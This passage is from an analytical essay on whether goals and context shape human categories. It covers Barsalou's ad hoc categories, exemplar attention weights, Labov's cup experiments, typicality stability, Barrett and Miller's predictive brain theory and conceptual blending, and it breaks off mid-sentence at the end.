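Weediness fits the idea that goals shape categories, since a tree is a weed only because it causes trouble for people. Height is harder to explain this way. Lynch and colleagues considered whether tall trees might be better because they give shade, but the experts had rarely mentioned shade as a concern. They also suggest that height might help to distinguish trees from shrubs. If so, an ideal can come from the contrast between a category and its neighbours rather than from the categorizer's goals. The study also can't show that goals changed which plants counted as trees, because the bottom of the rating scale stood for both "a very poor example"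 and "not a member". An expert who gave the tree of heaven a low rating may still have been sure that it was a tree.

Lynch and colleagues also describe work by the anthropologist Scott Atran, who used 104 pictures of Central American birds to compare University of Michigan students with the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala. The two groups broadly agreed on which birds resembled one another, and for both, small perching birds such as sparrows were the most similar to other birds on average. The students chose these as the "true" birds, but the Itzaj chose turkeys, and said that the wild turkey was a true bird because it was beautiful and had tasty meat.

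One person can also keep two systems of categories for the same things. In 1999, Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy reported seven studies of this using foods, which people class both by kind, as vegetables or meats, and by the occasion for eating them, as breakfast foods or snacks. When people sorted foods, they did so mainly by kind, although occasion had some influence. The two systems were useful for different inferences. Knowing that something is a breakfast food helps to predict when people will eat it, while knowing that it is a meat is more useful for predicting what it contains. Similarly, the landscapers in the tree studies sorted trees partly by use, but relied on scientific relationships when they reasoned about an unfamiliar property of a tree.

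### How changing the weights moves the chair

Exemplar theorists can account for the weak claim with a small change to the comparison between a new thing and remembered examples. Some features get more attention than others, and the amount of attention can change with the goal. In the standard version, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s from Medin and Schaffer's model, the similarity between two things x and y is

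s = exp(−c Σₘ wₘ |xₘ − yₘ|)

Here xₘ and yₘ are the two things' values on feature m, and wₘ is the attention weight on that feature. The weights add up to 1. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as the differences grow. Identical things have a similarity of 1, and very different things have a similarity near 0.

Suppose there are only two features, appearance and load-bearing. Appearance ranges from 0, for a thing that looks like an ordinary seat, to 1, for one that looks like a set of steps. Load-bearing is 1 if the thing would hold a standing adult and 0 if it would not. The kitchen chair is then (0, 1), a beanbag is (0.2, 0) and a stepstool is (1, 1). Let c be 2.

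Someone looking for a seat might put a weight of 0.9 on appearance and 0.1 on load-bearing. The weighted difference between the chair and the beanbag is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.28, which gives a similarity of exp(−2 × 0.28), or about 0.57. The weighted difference between the chair and the stepstool is 0.9, which gives a similarity of about 0.17. Someone who needs to change a light bulb might reverse the weights.

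| Weight on appearance | Weight on load-bearing | Chair and beanbag | Chair and stepstool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

The model calculates the probability of choosing a category by dividing the object's similarity to that category's examples by its total similarity to the examples of all the categories. If the beanbag is the only remembered seat and the stepstool the only remembered thing to stand on, the model classifies the chair as a seat with a probability of 0.78 under the first set of weights, and as a thing to stand on with a probability of 0.84 under the second. The more likely category switches from seat to thing to stand on when the weight on appearance falls below about 0.56, even though the chair, the features and the remembered examples stay the same.

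Barsalou had described the same mechanism in words. He wrote that when people judge diet foods, all properties irrelevant to the goal are "effectively weighted to zero". The weak claim therefore requires only a list of features and a way to change their weights. A standard classifier can't change its weights to match a goal, but an engineer could easily write a program that takes a goal as a second input and does so. Goal-dependence in the weak sense separates people from standard classifiers, but not from feature-based models in general.

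The model doesn't explain how a person who needs to change a bulb knows to consider whether an object can bear weight, or how that property got onto the list of features. Barsalou thought that predicting which properties a goal would bring to mind was perhaps one of the most difficult problems in the area, and he expected the solution to come from a theory of problem solving. Ideals also fit poorly into a pure exemplar model. People can compare a food with the ideal of zero calories even if they don't remember any such food, so the model would need to include points that don't correspond to any remembered example.

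### The argument that every category needs a goal

The 2023 paper by Lynn and colleagues goes further and argues for the strong claim. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. All goals are refinements of one basic goal, which is to keep the body in working order.
2. Perception serves goals, and it does so by detecting affordances.
3. The properties that someone perceives in an object depend on its physical form and on the affordances that the current goal requires.
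4. To categorize something is to give it meaning, and meaning is always relative to a goal.
5. Therefore no category exists without reference to a goal, and people construct categories at the time they perceive things.

The light bulb example shows how the steps are supposed to fit together. The person's goal of changing the bulb breaks down into smaller goals, some as basic as detecting the edges of objects or raising blood pressure enough to climb. Because a stepstool allows climbing, the person forms the category chair-as-stepstool, which gives the chair a new meaning.

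This is a plausible description of one episode, and it is close to Barsalou's account of building new concepts by adding properties to old ones. But the premises have to cover every category.

The boldest of these claims is that a disturbance in the body motivates each goal, and that the body's recovery signals that the person has achieved it. Lynn and colleagues adopt this claim explicitly "for the sake of argument" and apply it even to mathematics and economic transactions. Evolution gives some reason to take it seriously, since animals whose brains failed to keep them alive left no descendants. But evolution could explain why people can have goals at all without explaining each goal they have. Someone may ignore their hunger to keep working on a proof, and it would take evidence to show that their wish to finish it is itself a form of bodily regulation. The paper cites theoretical work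 on this point but doesn't test it.

Much of the argument doesn't depend on the premise about the body. A person who wants light can see a chair as a stepstool, regardless of where that desire ultimately comes from. Lynn and colleagues themselves say that a language model's goal is to produce natural-sounding text, although it has no physiology. They do rely on the body to extend their claim from many categories to all of them. They argue that meaning must be relative to a goal because otherwise nothing would connect it to the body. A reader who doesn't accept that all meaning needs a connection to the body has no reason, from this argument, to accept that all categories need goals.

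Perception often serves goals, but it does more than detect affordances. To judge whether a chair would bear their weight, someone who wants to stand on it to change a bulb has to see its legs, seat and material. These are just as visible to someone with no bulb to change. Lynn and colleagues allow for this by making properties depend partly on an object's "morphology", or physical form. The chair's form limits which goals it can serve and stays the same when people's goals change.

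The premise about properties also blurs the distinction between what an object affords and what a person cares about. James Gibson, the psychologist who coined the word "affordance", held that an affordance does not change when the observer's needs change. A sturdy chair would support an adult both before the bulb burned out and after the adult had replaced it. Whether the chair affords standing depends on the adult's size and balance, and a much heavier animal would break it. The goal makes this affordance worth noticing. On Gibson's view, then, affordances are relative to an agent but not to the agent's current goals, so inferring goal-dependent categories from affordances requires another step.

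The link between meaning and goals is easy to accept if "meaning" is short for "what this is good for just now", but then it doesn't cover other kinds of meaning. In the light bulb example, a person who has never stood on this chair infers that it will hold them from what they know about chairs in general. That knowledge is also useful for sitting, stacking and moving house. Since the category helps with so many goals, it isn't obvious that any one of them determines what belongs in it.

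Barrett takes a position close to the strong claim and reads Barsalou's experiments as showing that people construct all concepts flexibly as their goals change. The 1983 experiments cannot show this by themselves. Barsalou chose ad hoc categories because they differ from common ones, and he wrote that he was not trying to draw conclusions even about all ad hoc categories. He also found that common categories were readily available with no goal in view. The encyclopedia's entry recommends separating two ideas that are both called "ad hoc". One is that some categories cut across ordinary kinds to serve a goal. The other is that people never represent any category in quite the same way twice, which could be true of birds even if birds are an ordinary kind.

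### Birds and copper

Birds are evidence against the strong claim that goals shape all human categories. Anyone can see a robin, a pigeon and a hawk as a group without thinking of a purpose for them, whereas children, pets and family heirlooms form a group only in light of a goal, such as saving what matters from a burning house. Rosch and Mervis explained the difference by arguing that natural categories tend to follow clusters of properties in the world, which makes the categories as easy as possible to tell apart. Feathers, wings and beaks, for example, occur together regardless of people's goals.

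A defender of the strong claim can reply that people always have some goal. Barrett says that a person who lists the features of an apple as red, crunchy and tart has eating in mind, even if nobody mentioned it. The students who labelled robins as birds had at least the goal of finishing the experiment. This may well be true, but if recognizing something counts as a goal, every act of categorization has one, and the claim no longer predicts that any category will change. People who want to count birds, photograph them or scare them off a field have different goals but are dealing with the same animals.

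The findings on the Itzaj and the tree experts suggest that goals can change which members of a natural category are its best examples, and that experience can strengthen this effect, while the category's boundary stays roughly where it was. This is still goal-dependence as defined here, since the definition covers best examples as well as membership. But it is a much weaker claim than that birds would not be a category at all if people wanted nothing from them.

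Scientific kinds raise a similar objection. A chemist identifies copper by the number of protons in its atoms. An electrician can predict that it will conduct electricity, a plumber that it will not rust, and a sculptor that a statue made of it will turn green. The same category is also useful for goals nobody has thought of yet. A category built around one goal, such as "things to save from a fire", supports few predictions unrelated to that goal.

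De Benedetto (2024) argues in *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts* that twentieth-century philosophers of science tacitly treated "force" and "gene" like "dog" and "tree". They assumed that such a term keeps one meaning throughout a theory, applies to things because of their properties, and mainly serves to represent something in the world. More recent philosophers, who study scientific practice closely, have found that some of these terms vary with the context and with what scientists need them for. De Benedetto concludes that force, gene and hardness are better understood as goal-derived concepts.

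Mineralogists and engineers measure hardness differently. A mineralogist ranks minerals by which will scratch which, while an engineer presses a hard point into a piece of metal and measures the dent. Someone choosing a material for a watch glass worries about different kinds of damage than someone choosing one for a machine part. Such purposes plausibly helped to shape what mineralogists and engineers each mean by "hard".

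Even so, De Benedetto claims this only for several important scientific concepts. His argument means we cannot assume that a concept is free of goals just because it is scientific. It does not address the case of copper, nor does it imply that a material's properties depend on goals, since the metal still determines the size of the dent once the engineer has chosen a test.

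## How context changes what a concept covers

A category can change even when the goal stays the same. Someone who wants to change a light bulb in a kitchen can stand on a chair. In a stairwell with a four-metre ceiling, they need a ladder, and the category of things to stand on to change the bulb no longer includes the chair. The concept behind this category is therefore situated, meaning that it depends on the circumstances as well as the goal. The two are hard to separate in daily life because circumstances can prompt goals, as when a laid table makes people think of eating. To distinguish their effects, an experimenter has to hold one constant and vary the other.

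Situatedness also differs from vagueness. In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, Hampton (2007) defines a vague concept as one whose category has no clearly defined boundary, such as "tall". "Tall" is also situated, since someone who is tall in a classroom may be short on a basketball court. But a concept can be situated without being vague. If one fairground ride admits anyone over 1.2 metres and another admits anyone over 1.4, the boundary of "tall enough to ride" changes with the ride but is always exact.

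Some changes of context do not affect what people include in a category. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh tested whether people are vague in experiments only because they haven't been told why they are classifying things. They asked people to classify borderline members of eight common categories, giving some participants a practical purpose, others a technical or quasi-legal one, and a third group none. Contrary to prediction, having a purpose did not generally make people agree more with one another or with their own earlier answers. It did not generally change their classifications either.

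A word that names more than one concept is a separate case. "Chair", for example, can mean a piece of furniture or the person running a meeting. "The chair creaked and called for a vote" sounds like a joke because it uses both meanings at once. "The toddler and her father are both tall" sounds normal, even though each is tall by a different standard. The linguist Geeraerts treats distinguishing multiple meanings, vagueness and ambiguity as a necessary first step in studying word meaning.

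### Cups and bowls

In classic experiments published in 1973, the linguist William Labov tested how context affects naming. He showed people line drawings of cup-like vessels one at a time and asked them to name each one. One series began with an ordinary cup, and each later vessel was wider relative to its depth. People first named the drawings without any context. Labov then asked them to imagine someone drinking coffee from the vessel, or the vessel holding mashed potato on a dinner table or cut flowers on a shelf.

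When people imagined no contents, they all called the first vessel a cup. Fewer did as the vessels got wider, and use of "cup" fell sharply at the fourth and fifth vessels while "bowl" became more common. When people imagined mashed potato in the same drawings, about half called the third vessel a bowl, and the shift towards "bowl" was even larger for the fourth. In a passage that *Word Meanings* quotes, Labov complained that words shift, but that "the objects to which they must be applied shift with even greater rapidity".

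Labov turned his findings into a rule for using "cup", which a course handout, Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*, reproduces. Let r be the amount by which a vessel's ratio of width to depth differs from 1. People always say "cup" if r is no greater than a lower limit L. Between L and an upper limit U, they say it with a probability of

P("cup") = (U − r) / (U − L)

Each of eight features adds to L if the vessel has it. Five concern the vessel or what comes with it, such as a handle or a saucer. The other three concern whether it is used for food, for liquid food and for hot liquid food.

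Suppose a vessel is one and a half times as wide as it is deep, so r is 0.5. Let U be 0.9, let the vessel's own features contribute 0.2 to L, and let each of the three uses contribute 0.1. If the vessel holds flowers, L is 0.2 and the probability of "cup" is 0.57. Mashed potato is food but not liquid, so it raises L to 0.3 and the probability to 0.67. Hot coffee counts as all three uses, which raises L to 0.5, and everyone says "cup".

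The rule doesn't quite fit Labov's own results. Because features can only add to L, a vessel with no stated use should be less likely to count as a cup than one full of potato, but people called it a cup more often. They may have assumed that an empty vessel of this shape was meant for a hot drink, in which case they supplied their own context in the neutral condition.

The imagined contents also suggest a purpose, so the experiments do not completely separate circumstances from goals. Still, the participants' own goal was always to name the drawing. The purposes they imagined belonged to the person eating the potato or arranging the flowers.

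### How steady are judgments of typicality?

Context may also affect which members of a category seem typical. In 1987 Barsalou argued that typicality judgments are too unstable to reveal a fixed concept behind them. Scott (2003) reviews and disputes this argument in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*. The table combines Barsalou's figures for typicality with the psychologist Francis Bellezza's figures for two tasks in which people produced their own answers.

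| Task | Same person on two occasions | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating typicality | 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Naming members of a category | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Listing properties of a thing | about 0.50 | about 0.20 |

The figures in the first row are correlations, and the others measure how much two lists overlap. In every row, 1 means perfect agreement. Barsalou's participants rated the same items again after delays of up to a month, and the 0.80 figure excludes those who waited only an hour. Bellezza's participants repeated their task after a week.

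These figures look much lower than those of Rosch, who had found correlations above 0.90, but Rosch was comparing the average ratings of two groups. Averaging cancels out individual differences. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at roughly

R = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If two people's rankings of birds correlate at 0.45, the average rankings from two groups of 15 people would correlate at 0.92, and those from two groups of 100 at 0.99. A population can therefore have a stable ranking even if any two of its members disagree a good deal.

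Changes in a person's judgments over time don't prove that concepts are situated, because people can be inconsistent even when nothing around them has changed. Scott points out that Barsalou's participants judged very typical and very atypical items consistently and changed their minds mostly about those in between. Someone who rates robins a 7 and penguins a 1 as typical birds still has several numbers to choose from for a parrot. People were also more consistent when they ranked items than when they used a numerical scale, so some of the instability probably comes from the scale.

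Experiments that deliberately change the context are better evidence. In 1983 Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben asked people to rate how typical different beverages were after reading a sentence about two secretaries who gossiped over a drink during their mid-morning break. People rated coffee and tea as much more typical than they did without the sentence. Barsalou asked American students to judge how typical different birds were from different points of view. They rated robins and sparrows as highly typical for an American, and swans and peacocks for a Chinese person. Those ratings show what the students imagined a Chinese person would think, which may have little to do with what Chinese people think.

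Scott objects that the participants in such studies may have switched to a different concept. They could have been rating examples of "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning" while their concept of a beverage stayed the same. Scott tested the effect of context differently, by comparing two groups of students. One group, of 32, rated items in booklets that listed all the members of a category together. The other group, of 31, saw items from ten categories one at a time on a screen, in a different random order for each person. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90 or more in all four categories they shared. The second group's averages also correlated at 0.81 to 0.97 with those Rosch had published almost thirty years earlier.

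The result is less decisive than it looks, because everyone in the second group saw a different order, so any effects of the neighbouring items would tend to cancel out in the averages. Those effects should instead reduce agreement between individuals, which was slightly lower in the second group, at 0.39 compared with 0.46 in the booklet group. Scott attributes the difference to the words "fish", which can mean a creature or a kind of meat, and "animal", which may or may not include people, and agreement did fall most for those two categories. Changing the order of a list is also a much smaller change of context than putting mashed potato in a cup.

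### What comes to mind along with a concept

According to Barsalou, context effects occur because people seldom think about a category by itself. Barsalou (2015) defines a concept as a brain system that represents a category and controls how a person interacts with its members. The concept of a bicycle, for example, represents bicycles and guides the person who rides one. People have concepts of settings, actions and mental states as well as of objects.

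Barsalou (2012), in *Situated Conceptualization*, describes how concepts might work together when someone eats in a kitchen. Different brain systems process the setting (a kitchen), the agent (a diner), the object (food), the action (chewing) and the internal state (hunger) in parallel. Broader concepts such as "meal" then combine these parts into one situation. A situated conceptualization is the record that this processing leaves in the brain.

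On this theory, thinking about a bicycle usually brings a situation to mind, such as riding cautiously to work along a busy street. This helps the person predict more than they could from the bicycle alone, for example that there will probably be cars and that the rider should be ready to brake. The theory could also explain some of the variation in typicality ratings. Someone rating beverages might think of breakfast and put coffee near the top, then think of a party a month later and rate it lower.

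It is hard to establish that the street is part of the concept, though. It may be separate knowledge that comes to mind because bicycles and streets so often occur together. People would think of streets when they hear the word "bicycle" either way. Some researchers also argue that stable and unstable judgments belong to different levels. According to the review *Typicality*, stable judgments reflect how memory stores information, and unstable ones reflect which parts of that information a task draws on.

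### How close is "near"?

Lynn and colleagues use the word "near" to show how context can determine what a concept covers. In their example, an uncrewed aircraft has to identify one target with a camera, locate a second with another camera and listen to a third by radio. The first camera works within 0.3 miles, the second within 0.9 and the radio within 1.8. Whether the aircraft is near its target depends on which piece of equipment it needs. As a function of two objects, a and b, and a critical distance, c, the rule is

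near(a, b, c) is true if distance(a, b) < c

The task supplies c, so the same distance can count as near for one objective and not for another.

| Distance to the target | First camera (c = 0.3) | Second camera (c = 0.9) | Radio (c = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 miles | near | near | near |
| 0.6 miles | not near | near | near |
| 1.2 miles | not near | not near | near |
| 2.0 miles | not near | not near | not near |

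Lynn and colleagues present this as situated categorization, but it is equally an example of goal-dependence, because the objective changes from one column to the next. Varying the haze while keeping the aircraft's objective fixed would be a cleaner test. If haze reduced the first camera's range to 0.2 miles, an aircraft at 0.25 miles would no longer be near enough to identify the target.

Lynn and colleagues also scale distances to the sizes of the objects, so that small drones in formation fly closer together than piloted aircraft. If "near" meant "within five widths", it would mean within 40 centimetres for a cup 8 centimetres wide and within 50 metres for an aircraft 10 metres wide. The same rule would apply to both, with size as an additional variable.

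Other spatial words are harder to reduce to measurements. Feist and Gentner (2012) explain that geometric definitions are appealing and cover many uses of these words but not all. One proposal defines "in" as inclusion within a geometric space. But an apple on top of a well-filled fruit bowl may sit entirely above the rim, and most people would still say it was in the bowl.

### A new concept or a blank to fill in

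Lynn and colleagues say that the meaning of "near" changes when the aircraft switches from the camera to the radio. But their function stays the same, and only the value of c changes. Similarly, a person is "tall" if their height exceeds a standard that the context supplies. On this reading, people have one fixed concept of nearness with a blank that they fill in when they use the concept. On the other reading, the concept is the version with the blank filled in, because only that version determines which things are near.

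For "near", this disagreement is mostly about the word "concept". Geeraerts distinguishes what a word means in the language from what it means in a particular utterance. The function with a blank corresponds to the first meaning, and the completed function to the second. People who prefer different readings would still give the same answer for any distance and any piece of equipment.

The two readings can make different predictions for concepts that involve several properties. Hampton's *Concepts in human adults* describes an early version of prototype theory in which people add up a thing's weighted features and compare the total with a criterion for membership. A context could move only the criterion, which would be like changing c. It could also change the weights, as the goal did in the chair and stepstool example. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh allow for both, since they assume that the concept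 a person retrieves and the threshold for applying it may each vary between occasions.

Moving the criterion can bring things into a category or take them out, but it can't change their order. A target 0.2 miles away is nearer than one 0.6 miles away whatever the task. Labov's results fit this pattern, because people called wider vessels bowls more often both with and without the potato. But the students' bird ratings do not fit it. If robins are more typical than swans from one point of view and less typical from another, something other than the criterion has changed.

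As with the tree experts, context may change which examples seem best without changing what the category includes. An experimenter can check by asking people, in each context, how good an example something is and whether it belongs to the category at all. If context changes the category itself, both sets of answers should change. If only the typicality ratings change, the category's boundary has probably not changed.

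Researchers could also test Scott's suggestion that people were rating a more specific concept. One group could rate how typical various drinks are as beverages, and another could rate how likely people are to have each drink on a mid-morning break. If the two sets of ratings together predicted how typical the drinks seem after the story about the secretaries, researchers could explain the result as people combining what they already knew about beverages and breaks, without supposing that the concept of a beverage had changed.

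The fixed reading becomes less convincing if every new context needs another blank. In an example from the philosopher Charles Travis, a woman called Pia paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green. If a friend only cares how the leaves look, Pia can truthfully say that they are green. If a friend needs green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry, the same sentence seems false. A change in the required shade of green can't explain the difference, because the paint is the same shade both times. A defender of the fixed reading could add a blank for whether the colour has to be natural, but would then need another for leaves that look green only under a coloured lamp.

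A supporter of this reading therefore has to say in advance what the blanks are and how a context fills them. "Near" meets this requirement fairly well. Someone who learns that a new camera has a range of 0.5 miles can work out which positions are near enough to use it. Nobody has given a comparable list of blanks for "green", and if anything could go on that list, "one fixed concept with blanks" could describe any pattern of use.

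### Giving a classifier the context

A standard image classifier estimates P(class | image), the probability of each class given the picture. An engineer can add information about the circumstances, so that the classifier estimates P(class | image, context). In their table, Lynn and colleagues refer to this as using context to "condition" classification.

A classifier trained on equal numbers of cups and bowls might give Labov's third vessel a probability of 0.7 for "cup" and 0.3 for "bowl". If four out of five cups and bowls that hold mashed potato are bowls, an engineer can multiply 0.7 by 0.2 and 0.3 by 0.8, which gives 0.14 and 0.24. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.37 for "cup" and 0.63 for "bowl", so the label changes from "cup" to "bowl", as it did for many of Labov's participants. This calculation assumes that the potato affects how common each kind of vessel is but not what the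 vessels look like.

"Near" is even easier to reproduce. A classifier with two classes, "near" and "not near", needs only the distance d and the critical distance c as inputs:

P(near) = 1 / {1 + exp[−k(c − d)]}

The value of k determines how sharp the boundary is. If k is 10 and the target is 0.6 miles away, the probability of "near" is about 0.05 for the first camera, 0.95 for the second and almost 1 for the radio. What counts as near changes with the task, even though the classes and weights are fixed. One extra input is enough to reproduce this kind of situatedness, as with the weak form of goal-dependence.

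The form of that input affects whether the classifier can handle new equipment. If the developer enters the equipment's range in miles, the formula also works for a new camera with a range of 0.5 miles. If the developer only numbers the objectives 1, 2 and 3, the classifier can't determine what "near" means for a fourth. The training labels also have to reflect the context. If the people labelling the pictures wrote "cup" whatever the vessel held, the classifier would learn to ignore the contents.

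Somebody also has to decide which circumstances to record. A classifier that receives the camera's range but no weather information will still output "near" in thick haze. A pilot might notice the haze and realize it matters, even if nobody had mentioned visibility.

The classifier's output is also narrower than a situated conceptualization. It labels an aircraft 0.2 miles from its target "near" whether the task requires a photograph or a radio recording. If Barsalou is right, a person who understands "near" in that situation is also ready to use the camera or the radio, whichever the task requires.

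## Whether concepts are stored or built when needed

A pilot may judge what counts as near for a camera, and an hour later for a radio. On the traditional view, the pilot keeps a concept of "near" in long-term memory, as a fairly constant body of knowledge, and retrieves it for each task. People think flexibly, on this view, because they use unchanging concepts in different ways. On the opposing view, the pilot stores only ingredients and puts together a concept of "near" for each task.

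Barsalou took the opposing view in 1987, calling stable concepts in long-term memory an "analytic fiction", a phrase that Scott quotes. In *Ad hoc cognition*, Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) proposed that people may construct every concept, category and word meaning afresh each time they use it, and that its apparent stability may be an illusion. This goes beyond the finding that people make up categories such as things to save from a fire, because it also covers familiar categories such as cats and chairs.

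The two sides disagree about whether some of the same information comes to mind every time someone thinks about cats, and whether people store that information as a unit. Both accept that people have memories and that no two thoughts about cats involve exactly the same brain activity.

### How a brain might build a category

Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain*, give the most detailed account of how the brain could build concepts when needed. Earl Miller is a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Barrett is the psychologist who reads Barsalou's experiments as evidence that people construct all concepts flexibly. They start by describing the traditional view. In this view, when someone out for a walk meets a cat, the brain detects edges, combines them into ears and whiskers, and assembles a representation of a small furry object.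 It then compares this representation with a stored prototype or remembered examples, identifies a cat, and only then prepares to stroke it or step around it.

Barrett and Miller accept that sensory signals become simpler as the brain processes them. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin reach the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in areas packed with small, sparsely connected neurons. They then travel towards the limbic areas, which border the brain's deeper structures and connect directly to the centres that regulate the heart, gut and hormones. The neurons along this route are progressively larger, fewer and better connected, so a great many signals share a few cells. Detail is lost, leaving a summary such as "threat" or "reward".

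This compression already groups things. Suppose a sensory pattern s has x dimensions, and a function c compresses it into a summary with only n dimensions, where n is smaller than x. The patterns that share roughly the summary a form a category:

{s : c(s) ≈ a}

Two cats that look different can belong to this set because both lead to the same plan, such as bending down to stroke the cat.

Barrett and Miller depart from the traditional picture in how they explain feedback, the signals that travel the other way. They propose that before the details of the cat arrive, the limbic areas reassemble pieces of similar past situations into a rough plan of action. One set of signals carries the plan down to the brainstem and spinal cord, becoming more specific until it adjusts the heart rate and moves particular muscles. At the same time, copies of those signals pass back through the cortex to the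 sensory areas, where they serve as predictions of what the person will see, hear and feel. Because the plan is a summary that omits detail, it can expand into many possible versions. Barrett and Miller call this group of predicted versions a category.

At every stage, the brain compares incoming signals with its predictions. It suppresses signals that match and passes on those that don't as prediction errors. The errors help select one version from the group, and over time they change what the brain predicts. On this account, the person never looks up "cat" at the end of the process, because the category came first and shaped how the brain handled the input. A category is "constructed in the moment, not retrieved". Someone who wants a pet constructs a different cat category from someone who wants a mouse-catcher, and each category has its own best example.

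### Anatomy, recordings and inference

The parts of this account have very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Many small neurons feed into fewer, larger ones | Anatomy: cell measurements and traced connections in macaques and other mammals | Whether the resulting summaries are categories |
| Feedback connections outnumber incoming ones | Anatomy: counts in single areas, about 90% feedback in the primary visual cortex | How much each connection influences a neuron |
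| Activity becomes simpler and more relevant to behaviour along the way | Recordings from single neurons in macaques | Whether predictions cause the change |
| Feedback restrains incoming signals | Recordings of slow and fast electrical rhythms | Whether the slow rhythms amount to categories |
| Each category starts in the limbic areas as a plan for running the body | Inference from the rest | Most of it |

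The 90% figure isn't decisive, because nobody has a ratio for the whole cortex, as Barrett and Miller acknowledge, and a count of connections doesn't measure their strength. A few strong connections can make a neuron fire, while many weak ones only adjust how readily it does so. Barrett and Miller note that researchers regard the main input from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, as a "driver" of sensory signals. Many connections in the visual cortex also come from neighbouring neurons in the same area, and these don't fit neatly into either group.

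The recordings give better evidence that categories affect early processing. Single neurons respond to different features in different tasks, even in the primary visual cortex, so it is unlikely that each one has a fixed meaning. Rhythms of 12 to 30 cycles per second are strongest in the cortical layers that send feedback, and they seem to suppress the faster rhythms that accompany sensory input. Other recordings show that when animals learn a category, the differences that matter for the task come to produce larger changes in brain activity, much as training stretches a classifier's representation near a boundary.

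One such study sampled areas across the cortex and found the most stretching in the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain. It did not examine the limbic areas, and Barrett and Miller urge researchers to record there too. The evidence is therefore most limited for the limbic areas, where the theory says every category originates. Some evidence comes from connections that run from the anterior cingulate, a limbic area, to the primary visual cortex. Signals from the anterior cingulate appear to keep visual neurons firing after damage to the retina.

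A further difficulty is that neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, respond differently to different kinds of object within about 100 milliseconds. Barrett and Miller list this among the findings they still have to reconcile with their account. If an experimenter shows faces and houses in random order, the viewer can't predict which will come next, so any difference in the response must come from the picture itself. Barrett and Miller could answer that the viewer predicted both and the picture determined which prediction was used. But having "face" and "house" ready before every picture is close to retrieving them.

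The scientists who commented on the theory in Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* were sympathetic. Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, called it a fresh perspective and pointed to its treatment of the limbic areas as the source of predictions, since most researchers look to other parts of the cortex. In the same article, Barrett called that starting point arbitrary and said the team could easily have picked another. But the paper presents the limbic origin as a core postulate and uses it to argue that categories ultimately serve the body's energy needs. That argument is much weaker if the starting point is arbitrary.

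In a brief comment, the Canadian writer Stephen Downes (2026) finds the theory plausible if categorization means something like pattern recognition rather than attaching a word or concept to an experience. The distinction matters because Barrett and Miller use "categorize" very broadly, saying it can apply even to single-celled organisms. A person's brain could group signals from the first synapse onwards, and the person could still have a stable body of knowledge about cats.

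The theory also relies on memory. In the Nautilus interview *How Does Your Brain Know a Cat Is a Cat?*, Barrett explained that the brain predicts by remembering "bits and pieces of the past", not whole episodes. This makes the theory closely related to the exemplar account of concepts. Barrett and Miller accept the comparison but deny that the brain draws its examples from an existing category. They leave testing their account against prototype and exemplar models to future work, so no experiment on people's choices yet distinguishes the three.

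### Putting old knowledge into new combinations

Barrett told Nautilus that people can know what Medusa is without having met her, because they know about snakes and monsters. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who co-wrote the four-row table, developed a general theory of such combinations, which they called conceptual blending. A blend begins with two or more inputs, each a small packet of knowledge about a thing or situation. The thinker finds correspondences between the inputs, then carries over only some elements of each, a step called selective projection. The result can have structure that none of the inputs had.

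*Blending and Conceptual Integration*, Turner's web page on the theory, gives a riddle as an example. A Buddhist monk starts up a mountain path at dawn, arrives at sunset, spends the night there, and walks back down the next day between dawn and sunset. Is there a place on the path that he occupies at the same hour on both days? The riddle becomes easy if the solver imagines both journeys on one day. Two monks then set out at dawn from opposite ends of the path, so they must meet, and the meeting point is the answer. The solver has combined two inputs, the journeys, by keeping the path and the hours but dropping the dates, which produces an encounter that happened on neither day.

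Algebra gives the same answer. Let u(t) and d(t) be the monk's distance from the foot of the path at hour t on the way up and on the way down, and let L be the length of the path. The difference u(t) − d(t) is −L at dawn and +L at sunset. Since the monk cannot jump, the difference must be zero at some hour in between. People can solve the riddle without the blend, but most would find it easier to imagine the two monks.

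Compound words also show how selective the projection can be. "House boat" and "boat house" combine the same two words, but a house boat is a boat that people live in, and a boat house is a building that shelters boats. Some compounds have typical features that belong to neither part. In experiments published in 1987, Hampton asked people to list properties of pets, birds, and pet birds. Pet birds live in cages and talk, which is not typical of pets or birds in general.

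The pet bird example also shows that a new feature isn't always constructed. Someone who lists "talks" as a feature of pet birds may have worked it out by combining "pet" and "bird", but may equally have remembered a parrot. In that case, the feature came from memory, even though neither concept contained it.

"The greeble on the table" is a clearer example, because nobody has encountered a greeble. A reader needs both "on" and "table" to guess that it is small and light. "On" implies that the table supports the greeble, but not that the greeble is small, since a lorry can be on a bridge. A table is a raised surface, perhaps a metre or two across, that would collapse under a lorry. The reader would not make the same guess about an offer "on the table" in a negotiation, because the phrase no longer refers to a physical table.

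That is good evidence that people can build a new concept from a few words, but it doesn't show that they also build the concept of a table. A reader could retrieve stable concepts of "on" and "table" and use ordinary reasoning to reach the same conclusion about the greeble. Blending needs inputs, and the theory allows for people storing those inputs whole.

Blending theory also leaves open why a blend takes one feature and drops another. In the preface to their 2002 book, excerpted in Scriptura's *The Way We Think*, Fauconnier and Turner attribute the origins of language, art, religion and science to blending. But while the theory can explain any combination after someone has made it, it doesn't yet predict which combinations people will make.

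### Goals at the top

In *Conceptual blending in humans and language models*, Lynn (2026) treats this as the central puzzle about blending and argues that the answer depends on the person's goal. Lynn's model is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the level below. A goal such as reaching a light bulb predicts the affordances that would achieve it, such as elevation and support, and these predict what the person should look for in a chair. Errors pass back up the hierarchy and change the predictions.

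How much an error changes a prediction depends on precision, which measures how reliable each source of information is. In the simplest case,

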